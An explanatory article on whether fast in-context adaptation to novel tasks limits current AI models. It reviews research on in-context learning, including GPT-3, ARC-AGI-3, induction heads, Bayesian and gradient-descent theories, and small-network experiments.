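# Whether fast in-context adaptation to novel tasks limits current AI models

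## What it means to adapt to a new task in context

In-context adaptation is an AI model's ability to learn an unfamiliar task from its input, such as instructions, a few worked examples or the results of its own earlier attempts, without being retrained. People do this constantly. Someone new to a card game, for example, usually plays passably after a few hands. For years AI models seemed much worse at this than at the tasks they had been trained on, and some researchers saw this weakness as the main obstacle to general AI, which could do roughly whatever a person can.

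A language model is a neural network, a large calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by making the network repeatedly predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Afterwards they normally stay fixed. Anything else that shapes an answer has to come through the context, which is everything the model takes as input when it produces its next output, including instructions, examples, earlier moves and its own notes. In symbols, the output is f(w, c), where w is the weights and c is the context, and a person typing a request changes only c.

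Suppose the context contains three pairs, lamp → plamp, bird → dbird and stone → estone, followed by the word chair and an arrow with nothing after it. Most readers will notice that the last letter gets copied to the front, and will write rchair. If a model also writes rchair, it is using the pairs, because chair alone doesn't show what the task is. Getting better at a task from what is in the context, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

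The three pairs don't determine the rule on their own. They fit "copy the last letter to the front, unless the word begins with c" just as well as the same rule without the exception. Choosing the simpler rule requires a preference for simple rules and the knowledge that words have letters, one of which comes last. A language model stores this preference and knowledge in its weights, so it must have acquired them through earlier, slower learning.

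Researchers describe the arrangement as an outer loop, in which training adjusts the weights over many tasks or texts, and an inner loop, in which the model uses one context to work out one task. Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it learns further ones quickly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calls the inner loop "in-context learning". *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) uses the terms slightly differently. It reserves "meta-learning" for systems deliberately designed to adapt, and treats in-context learning as something that arises by itself when a network trains on text. Although nobody arranges the text as lessons, documents are full of lists, glossaries and other repeated patterns, and a network that picks up a pattern early in a document predicts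 the rest of it better.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a broad definition. Any set of sequences counts as training for some kind of in-context learning if the best predictor with access to the whole history makes smaller errors than the best predictor with only the current item and its position. This includes small cases, such as working out what "it" refers to in a sentence, as well as following an instruction or experimenting with a device to find out how it works. A model may be strong at one of these and weak at another, so its score on word pairs may not indicate how well it would do on games.

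### Three timescales

The lamp and bird example shows the shortest timescale: someone supplies the examples in a single prompt, and the model answers.

Learning by trial within one episode takes longer and is more demanding. The model gets no example pairs, so it has to act, observe what happens and change its approach, as a person does with a game that has unlabeled buttons. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) used a very small task of this kind, a repeated choice between two options with unknown payoffs, alongside a task of predicting numbers. They found that language models got better at learning itself when several related tasks followed one another in the same context.

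In long episodes, performance also depends on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its history and passes on its actions. Because a context has limited space, the harness affects what information is still available to the model after several hundred moves. A model that works out a rule at move 20 but has no record of it by move 200 will look like a slow learner, whatever its real ability.

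Continual learning means retaining new knowledge or skills for weeks. Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a huge bottleneck in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Patel described writing a text with a model, paragraph by paragraph. The model's early suggestions were bad. They improved after Patel rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes.

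"Fast in-context adaptation" covers learning from examples in a prompt and learning by trial within an episode, but not retention over weeks. A system can have either ability without the other. A model might master an unfamiliar game in ten minutes and have to start from nothing the next morning. If a company retrains a model every week on records of its work, the model might retain a good deal but still be slow at anything new to it. Arguments about AI at work often conflate the two abilities, as Patel's essay does.

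### Skill, and how a system came by it

A high score on a task does not show whether the system adapted to it. A network trained on a million words with their last letters copied to the front will answer rchair without having learned anything from the three pairs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the Google researcher François Chollet based his argument about how to test AI on this problem. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, he wrote, developers can give a system as much skill as they like. When a person plays chess well, we infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer the same of a chess program. Chollet therefore proposed to define intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, roughly how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

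That definition depends on the tasks being new, and newness is a matter of degree. A novel task is one whose rule or solution method was not in the training data, but applying a practised rule to the word "chair" is slightly new, a different letter-moving rule is newer, and a puzzle without letters is newer still. Chollet's scale runs from a classifier that handles unseen photographs of cats and dogs, through a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen, to systems that handle tasks sharing only abstract features with anything they have encountered. Chollet also asked whether a task is new only to the system or also to its developers. If the developers know what the test looks like, they can do the adapting themselves by preparing the system for it.

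With current models, this preparation can run almost unattended. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper introducing the foundation's test of unfamiliar games, describes how a model can invent puzzles similar to those in a public test, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, possibly millions of times. The test puzzles may then be so similar to the practised ones that the model has little adapting left to do. This is a form of contamination, a term that also covers the cruder case in which the test's own tasks were in the training data. The resulting skill is real and may be useful, but it is poor evidence of how well the model learns.

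### From learning to learn to GPT-3

The idea of training a system to learn predates language models by decades. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis modeled this on evolution, a slow process that produced brains that learn quickly. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and two colleagues trained a network with a memory until it could learn new quadratic functions much faster than the procedure that had trained it. Much more work followed in the 2010s. As Lampinen and colleagues recount, one branch kept all the fast learning inside the network's memory, first to classify items from a few examples and soon after to learn tasks through trial and reward. Another branch, begun by Chelsea Finn and colleagues in 2017, looked for starting weights that a few small updates could adapt to a new task.

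In much of this research, people deliberately assembled families of related tasks. GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, had no such curriculum. It was what people now call a base model, a language model trained to predict text, and it answered at once, without extended reasoning. OpenAI had tried the same approach with GPT-2, which answered 4% of one set of factual questions correctly. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many. Without changing those weights, Brown and colleagues tested it with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), with one example added ("one-shot"), and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests.

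| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Restore a word whose letters were rotated | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Remove symbols inserted between letters | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Examples helped GPT-3 only modestly with trivia, where the answers must already be in the weights. But most of its success on word puzzles with rotated letters or inserted symbols depended on examples. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 seemed to learn these tasks on the spot, though they could not rule out that similar puzzles were in the training text. The model also used invented words sensibly after a single definition. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it wrote a sentence about two people who "screeghed" at each other.

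"Few" meant a hundred examples in the word puzzles, far more than a person would want, and Brown and colleagues thought that one example, or none, made for a fairer comparison with people. GPT-3's complete failure on reversed words may have had little to do with learning, since it received text in chunks averaging about 0.7 of a word and had to work out the spelling inside each chunk. For ordinary tasks such as translation, a model may mainly use the examples to identify which of its existing skills to apply. Lampinen and colleagues point to experiments by Min and others in which models still did well when the answers in the examples were random. Brown and colleagues placed in-context learning on a spectrum from recognising a practised task to learning one from scratch, and added that even for people it is unclear which abilities are learned from scratch.

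OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, introduced reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. On the lamp and bird puzzle, such a model can write down a possible rule, check it against each pair, and try another if it fails. The written steps become part of the context, so later steps can build on them. *ARC-AGI-3* credits reasoning models with the first real signs of adaptation to new problems in language models, and reports that base models still did poorly in March 2026 on grid puzzles from 2019.

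### Three claims inside one question

Anyone who says that fast in-context adaptation limits current AI models, and plans around that limit, makes three claims: adaptation lags behind the models' other abilities, the lag limits what they can do, and the lag will last. Each claim needs different evidence, and people who accept one often reject another.

Showing that models lag in adapting to new tasks requires comparing them with people on the same unfamiliar tasks, and with their own performance on other tasks. There were good reasons to expect a lag. Brown and colleagues opened their paper by observing that people need only a few examples or a simple instruction for tasks that the systems of the day struggled with, and they noted that GPT-3 was trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime. As late as November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast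 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A few months later, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best systems scored below 1% on games that people could solve without instructions. Those who doubt the lag could answer that a low score can hide an ability to learn if the input is awkward, as GPT-3's word chunks may have been, or if the harness discards the history. They could also point out that larger models in the GPT-3 family often benefited more from examples.

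It is harder to establish whether the lag limits anything useful, because that requires tracing failures at real work to poor adaptation and ruling out other causes. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already contain enough knowledge of it and the field offers an exact check on answers. Supplying both costs money for each field. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) discusses companies that build practice environments for web browsers and Excel, and makes the similar point that people do not rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel still held this view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), complaining that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but cannot be Patel's video editor.

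Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a reply to the 2025 essay. Greenblatt thought that models were limited on most useful tasks by something other than learning on the job. In software engineering, for example, models at that time failed because they were poor agents or got confused. Greenblatt also expected developers to make up for inefficient learning with more practice, more computing power and the ability to share a lesson learned once with every copy. Both sides relied mostly on experience and judgement. Patel's examples come from one small business and concern whether models retain what they learn more than how they handle a task for the first time. The mathematical successes fit both accounts, because mathematics offers plenty of written knowledge and exact checking, and the Foundation expected models to do well under those conditions.

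The claim that the lag will last is a forecast, based on trends and on some reason to expect the obstacle to persist. In June 2025 Patel saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a person by 2032. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* replied with even odds by the end of 2028, expecting AI to be speeding up AI research by then. In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years and cited in-context learning as a precedent, since GPT-3 had not solved it and it had improved gradually. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to be as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 because of automated research. The ARC Prize Foundation had made a narrower prediction, that models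 would keep needing more moves than people to master a new game, but it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026 that this had not held.

Patel gave up the long forecast but kept the complaint about present models. The researcher Ege Erdil, by contrast, expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store within a year but has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. These forecasts are consistent only if something besides learning new games is holding automation back.

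As of December 2026, the best models can master the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserves their reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with such a harness. How far this ability extends beyond such games, and how much its remaining gaps limit models, is still disputed.

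## Theory: how a network with fixed weights can learn from its input

A spreadsheet that fits a straight line to two columns of numbers gives a new slope when the numbers change, although its formulas stay the same. A language model with fixed weights can learn from its context in the same sense. In the expression f(w, c), the weights w can hold a procedure for learning, and the context c supplies the data. Researchers have proposed several such procedures and disagree about which ones real models use.

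### Attention and the induction head

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers, or vector. The vectors pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between the vectors, and a small ordinary network then transforms each vector separately.

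For attention, the layer multiplies every vector by three matrices of weights, which gives each position a query q, a key k and a value v. It then updates position i by comparing that position's query with the keys at positions up to i, and taking an average of the values in which better matches count for more. Leaving out a scaling constant:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

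Training fixes the matrices, but the shares a_ij depend on the text. With the same weights, a token may draw on its neighbor in one prompt and on a word 500 tokens back in another. A layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, each called a head.

Two attention heads in different layers are enough for a simple kind of learning. Suppose the context is 7 Q 4 M 9 7. A head in an early layer copies into each position a record of the token before it, so the vector for Q also records that 7 came before it. At the second 7, a head in a later layer finds the position whose previous token was 7, which is Q, and makes Q more probable as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call the later head an induction head and write its rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The rule works whatever A and B are, so it can complete a pair of tokens that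 never occurred together in training.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Early on, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the researchers had only correlational evidence. They conjectured that most in-context learning in these models comes from a looser version of the circuit, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones. In later theoretical work on how the circuit arises, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time needed in a minimal version of the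 task grows with the square of the context length.

To solve the lamp and bird puzzle, a model has to work out which task the examples illustrate. It cannot simply copy the answer, because "rchair" appears nowhere in the context.

### Averaging over possible tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the way documents hang together. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A network that predicts such text well must work out early on what kind of document it is reading. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", it can use the same skill to infer that the task is to name a nationality. In symbols, for an input x and a possible answer y:

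p(y | x, prompt) = Σ_tasks p(y | x, task) p(task | prompt)

The model combines the predictions for each possible task, giving more weight to tasks that fit the prompt better. By Bayes' rule, p(task | prompt) is proportional to p(task) × p(prompt | task). The prior, p(task), is the task's weight before any examples, and in this account it comes from training. The examples affect only p(prompt | task).

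This lets us calculate how many examples an unusual task requires. Suppose a rule has a prior of one in a million and a single familiar rival has nearly all the remaining probability. If each example is ten times as probable under the unusual rule as under the familiar one, the odds in favor of the unusual rule grow tenfold per example. The two rules are about equally probable after six examples, and the unusual one reaches about 99% after eight. If each example is only twice as probable under the unusual rule, it takes about 20 examples to make the two equally probable. Examples that fit two rules equally well, as the lamp and bird pairs can, don't change the relative odds of those rules. A rule with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero however many examples support it.

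The number of examples needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the task's rarity. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports a result of the same form, in which the error for a certain mixture of N possible sources and a context of length τ is at most about log(N)/τ. Increasing N from a thousand to a million doubles this bound, and doubling the context length returns it to its original value.

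Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the predictions become as good as possible, provided that each example carries more information about the task than the odd format of a prompt takes away. They also assumed that the task belongs to the family behind the training text. When they broke this assumption by training small networks on artificial text from five sources and giving them prompts from five new ones, in-context learning failed.

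Whether this limits learning of novel tasks depends on what the prior covers. A network that had stored only five whole tasks could not infer a sixth. If it had instead learned operations such as copying and reordering, with a prior over their combinations, it could assign some probability to a rule it had never seen. Xie and colleagues suggest this as a possible way to learn unseen concepts. The Bayesian account therefore allows for language models doing more than retrieving practised tasks, but it implies that learning a rule from a few examples requires a prior that already gives that rule, or its parts, a reasonable probability. The same holds for people, whose priors come from evolution and experience.

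### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

The Bayesian formula specifies which answer a learner should give but not how a stack of layers could compute it. One proposal is that the layers imitate gradient descent, the method developers use to train the network. Gradient descent repeatedly measures the error and changes the weights in the direction that would reduce it fastest.

Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3, and the model y = wx with w starting at 0. Here w is a single number to be learned from the context, separate from the network's own weights. Half the summed squared error is

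L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

and its slope is (w − 2) + 2(2w − 4) = 5w − 10, which is −10 at the start. One step at a rate of 0.1 moves w to 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the prediction for the query is 3. The slope is now −5, a second step moves w to 1.5, and the prediction becomes 4.5. A single step at a rate of 0.2 would have gone straight to w = 2 and the correct answer, 6.

A simplified form of attention produces the same numbers. Linear attention leaves out the exponentials and the division, so its output is just Σ v_i (k_i · q). Let each pair's key be its x, its value 0.1 times its y, and the query 3. The output is

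0.2 × (1 × 3) + 0.4 × (2 × 3) = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3

which equals the prediction after one step. Gradient descent first adds up 0.1 × y × x over the pairs to get w and then multiplies by 3, whereas attention multiplies by 3 inside the sum. The layer never computes w, but it gives the answer that the updated w would give.

For a second step, the first layer must also correct the examples. It subtracts what w = 1 already explains, so the targets 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second identical layer then adds 0.1 × 1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 × 6 = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. This is the construction of von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, who showed that one layer of linear attention can carry out one step and K layers can carry out K. (They average the error over the pairs, which only rescales the rate.)

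They then trained single layers on thousands of regression problems and found that the layers behaved almost exactly like one well-tuned gradient step. Both also failed in the same way on inputs much larger than those in training, because training had fixed a learning rate that suited the usual problems. In the example, a rate of 0.2 is perfect for inputs 1 and 2, but with the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6) the same step overshoots to w = 4 and predicts 12 for an input of 3, when the correct answer is 6.

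In ordinary text, an input and its answer are in separate tokens. Two-layer networks handled this by merging neighboring tokens in the first layer and taking the gradient step in the second. The merging resembles the first half of the induction circuit.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a different construction and finds that the method a trained network resembles depends on its depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Networks with eight or more layers gave almost the same answers as least squares, which finds the best-fitting line exactly. When the data were noisy, the best match was ridge regression, which pulls w towards zero. For the two pairs above, least squares gives w = 10/5 = 2, and ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives w = 10/6, so the prediction drops from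 6 to 5.

Ridge regression with the right penalty also gives the Bayesian prediction for someone who expects small values of w and noisy data. The two accounts are compatible because a network can approximate the Bayesian prediction by running a learning algorithm. That algorithm may not be gradient descent, though. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which also uses information about how the slope changes and so needs fewer steps than gradient descent.

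### What one pass cannot compute

If each layer performs one step of gradient descent, a network with 50 layers performs 50 steps. The same kind of limit applies to any calculation in which each step needs the result of the last. A layer can do many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps the network can do in sequence.

Tracking five cups through a long list of swaps, one swap at a time, takes as many steps as there are swaps. A faster method works out the combined effect of neighboring swaps in pairs, then of pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but the network has a fixed number of layers.

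Complexity theorists make this precise with TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input gets longer, whose size grows only polynomially, and whose gates can take majority votes. Such a circuit can imitate one transformer layer, and therefore any fixed stack of them. A transformer that answers at once can thus solve only problems in TC⁰, given realistic limits on numerical precision. Most theorists believe that tracking the cups lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that even whether TC⁰ equals the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time remains open.

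Written reasoning removes this limit, because the model makes another full pass for every token it writes. In the cup problem, it can write down the arrangement after every swap, so each pass only has to apply one swap to the last arrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much computational power a given amount of writing adds. The table summarizes their results, with a refinement from Kolaitis and Sengupta in the second row.

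| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Also anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a slightly modified transformer. In the proof, the model writes out the history of a simple computer one step at a time and uses attention to look up what the computer last stored at a given place. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also shows that a transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. In its experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on serial problems such as combining permutations, especially for networks with few layers.

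Learning a new rule is often serial too. A model can compare many stored rules with the examples in parallel in one pass. But if each guess depends on how the previous one failed, a model that answers immediately soon runs out of layers. A reasoning model can write down each guess and continue from there. In the regression problem, it could write w = 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) studies how training can produce this behavior.

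These limits apply to inputs of unbounded length. They don't prevent a deep model from following 20 swaps in one pass, and they don't give the length at which a particular model will fail.

### Do real language models work this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the gradient-descent results show only that some transformer can imitate gradient descent on some task, not that models trained on ordinary text do so. The networks in the experiments were trained on the same sort of regression problem they were tested on, in a fixed format of inputs and answers. In a model the size of LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, von Oswald's construction would need some matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

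Shen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of learning directly in LLaMa-7B and found that examples in the prompt changed its outputs differently than gradient descent on the same examples did. For example, the order of the examples affects a language model's answers but not the result of gradient descent on the whole set at once. This is weaker evidence against versions of gradient descent that update on one example at a time, because their results also depend on order. Even so, it is up to those who claim that language models run gradient descent internally to provide evidence for it.

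More recent work from Google Research might seem to meet that burden. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a context on a transformer layer is always identical to that of a small change in weights. Suppose attention produces 3 from the query alone and 5 when the context is present, and the next weight is 2. With the context, the result is 2 × 5 = 10. Without it, a weight of 10/3 would give the same result, because 10/3 × 3 = 10. For vectors, if a is the output without the context, δ the change that the context makes, and W the next weight matrix, the equivalent update is

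ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The identity is exact, but the computer never performs the update, and a different query generally requires a different update. The identity also holds for an untrained network with random weights, which will learn nothing useful from its prompt. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive updates as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written that way. To count as evidence of learning, the steps would have to reduce the error on the task in the prompt. The paper shows that they do for linear attention with suitable weights, and supports this with experiments on simple regression, but this does not answer Shen's question about language models.

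In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled attention heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, using prompts with ten examples each. They compared induction heads with heads that carry a "function vector", a compact representation of the task. Adding such a vector to a model's calculation can make it perform the task without any examples. Disabling the function-vector heads badly reduced accuracy. In models with over a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the researchers spared the heads that did both jobs.

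This contradicts the stronger conjecture of Olsson and colleagues, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement. Olsson's group measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads also mattered more than function-vector heads in most of Yin and Steinhardt's models. Induction heads also remain essential for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all induction heads reduced two small language models to chance at predicting artificial token sequences and severely impaired a third. Induction heads may matter in training too, since Yin and Steinhardt saw some function-vector heads begin as induction heads and never saw the reverse.

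The evidence that comes closest to showing rule learning uses patterns of made-up words. After "kel dax dax", the sequence "miv zot" should continue with "zot", but the model can't copy what followed an earlier "zot" because there isn't one. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that three sets of attention heads produce the answer. The first converts the words into roles, so that both sequences begin A, B. The second predicts the next role, B, and the third looks up which word fills it. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that small transformers trained from scratch on such patterns also develop heads of the first type.

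A function vector closely resembles the inferred task of the Bayesian account, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends that account to large language models. The evidence from real models so far favors the view that they form a representation of the task and then apply it. It is much less clear how they form one for a task unlike any in training, because most of these experiments used familiar tasks or very simple patterns.

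### Possibility and performance

A system can learn a new function from its input while its weights stay fixed. Researchers settled this old argument by writing down weights that do it. Theory also shows why a model that reasons in writing can carry out learning procedures that the same model seemingly cannot carry out when it answers immediately.

The theory does not predict how quickly a given model will learn a given task. The Bayesian formula would give the number of examples needed if we knew the prior, but nobody can determine the prior that a large language model assigns to an unfamiliar puzzle. Even in the experiments Xie and colleagues ran on artificial data, where they knew the true prior, networks with 12 and 16 layers predicted the training text equally well but scored 81% and 85% on in-context learning, and an older type of network scored 96%. A result about what a transformer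 can compute also does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. For example, a transformer can easily reverse a short word in a single pass, but GPT-3 almost never did so.

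## Experiments on small networks trained from scratch

Researchers train small networks on artificial tasks to find out whether training produces weights that can learn new tasks in context. Large language models are poorly suited to this because nobody can list the tasks in their training text, a problem Brown and colleagues faced with GPT-3's word puzzles. When researchers generate every training example themselves, they know which tasks the network has seen and can measure how far a test task departs from them.

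### Learning a function from examples

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear functions of 20 numbers, which multiply each number by its own coefficient and add up the results. The researchers drew new random coefficients for every training prompt, and the network had to predict each output from its input and the input-output pairs before it. The training data covered 32 million functions and included no text.

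The researchers then tested the network on new functions. Twenty examples are just enough to determine 20 coefficients, so least squares makes no error at that point. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Memory can't account for this, because picking the closest of the 32 million training functions would have given an error of about 0.2. In another run, the researchers trained the network on only 10,000 different functions, and it did nearly as well, even though the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.5.

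Garg and colleagues trained separate networks on other kinds of function, again with 20 inputs. The table compares the networks' errors on new functions with those of standard methods that learn from the same examples.

| Kind of function | Examples | Transformer | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | 0 (least squares) |
| Linear, with only 3 coefficients that matter | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
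| Decision tree, four questions deep | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Small neural network | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (gradient descent) |

The transformer needed fewer examples than XGBoost to learn the decision trees because it had been trained entirely on trees of exactly this depth, whereas XGBoost is a general tool. When the researchers replaced each of XGBoost's inputs with its sign, which is all that matters in these trees, XGBoost's error fell to 0.31.

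The linear network was also less accurate on problems with larger numbers. Tripling the size of the inputs raised its error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58, while tripling the coefficients instead raised it only to 0.028. The single-layer networks of von Oswald and colleagues had the same weakness for large inputs, so these networks learn a method tuned to their training problems, which can fail when the numbers change even though the rule is still linear.

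### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested how few training functions are too few for a network to learn new ones in context. They trained transformers on fixed sets of linear functions with eight coefficients, giving them up to 16 slightly noisy examples at a time. The largest sets had about a million functions. Total training stayed at 128 million sequences, so a network with a small set saw each function far more often.

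Two ideal predictors served as benchmarks for the networks. One is the Bayesian average over the functions in the training set, which rules out all other functions. The other is ridge regression, which allows for any coefficients. Suppose the training set contains only y = x, y = 2x and y = 5x, and the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), which come from y = 3x. The correct output for an input of 3 is then 9. The Bayesian average puts nearly all its weight on y = 2x, the closest function in the training set, and predicts 6. Ridge regression, with the noise level from the experiment, predicts about 8.6.

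Networks trained on up to about 64 functions behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new functions. With larger sets, they behaved more like ridge regression. To locate the turning point, called the task-diversity threshold, Raventós and colleagues trained the networks on more sequences from the same functions. The extra training made networks more like the memorizing predictor when the set had fewer than about 16,000 functions, and more like ridge regression, on both new and old functions, when it had more than about 33,000.

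It is odd that a network ever crosses this threshold, because the memorizing predictor makes the smallest possible error on the training set, however large the set is, and training therefore always favors it. A network that can learn new functions has, in a sense, failed to fit its training data as well as it could. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. A Bayesian can reply that the network's prior is broader than its training set, but then has to explain where that prior came from.

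In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) propose that a network generalizes when the gain from memorizing is too small to justify the added complexity. Storing thousands of separate functions takes a more complicated solution than storing one general method, and training favors simple solutions. They reproduced the effect in linear regression, classification and guessing the mix of balls in an urn. A formula with three fitted numbers predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without access to their weights.

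The threshold depends on the network. Raventós and colleagues found a lower threshold in a smaller transformer, between about 2,000 and 4,000 functions, presumably because it had less capacity to memorize. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, also lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy.

How the threshold grows with the difficulty of the problem matters more for the question of general learning. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Over the same range, the number of possible functions grows far faster, from 10⁸ to 10³² if each coefficient has ten rough settings. If other skills scale like this, a network could learn to handle a vast range of tasks after practising on a tiny fraction of them.

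### Tasks outside the training range

The researchers in that experiment drew the test functions in the same way as the training functions, so the test functions were new only in a narrow sense. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left a whole region of possible functions out of training. They treated the coefficients of a linear function as an arrow in ten-dimensional space, trained each network only on arrows within a certain angle of a fixed direction, and tested it on arrows pointing anywhere, including almost the opposite way.

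When the training angles stopped short of about 120°, networks did well inside their training range and worse outside it. Networks trained on wider ranges did about equally well in every direction. Noise moved this change to about 135°. Any Bayesian predictor whose prior covered only the training range would fail outside it, because it could never choose a direction there. But the networks generalized less far than the angles suggest, because in ten dimensions most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, and about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of it. Training on the half of all directions within 90° was not enough for networks to do equally well in every direction.

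*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) supports the basic finding with a mathematical analysis showing that diverse training can let a network handle tasks that had zero probability in training. Experiments on GPT-2-style transformers gave the same result. Diversity also sped up training, because the network first learned what the tasks had in common and then learned their differences much more quickly.

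Narrow training also had an advantage. Given only a few examples, Goddard's specialized networks beat least squares on tasks within their training range, because their stronger prior left them less to infer from the examples.

The results are much worse when a task belongs to no family in the training data. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer of the same size as Garg's on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves. It identified the right family and predicted well when given points from a new line or a new wave. When given points from the sum of a line and a wave, it fitted neither the sum nor any other function the examples would justify, unless the line or the wave was so dominant that the sum nearly belonged to a trained family. Networks trained on waves handled fairly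 rare frequencies but failed at extreme ones, which made up only about 100 of the billion training sequences.

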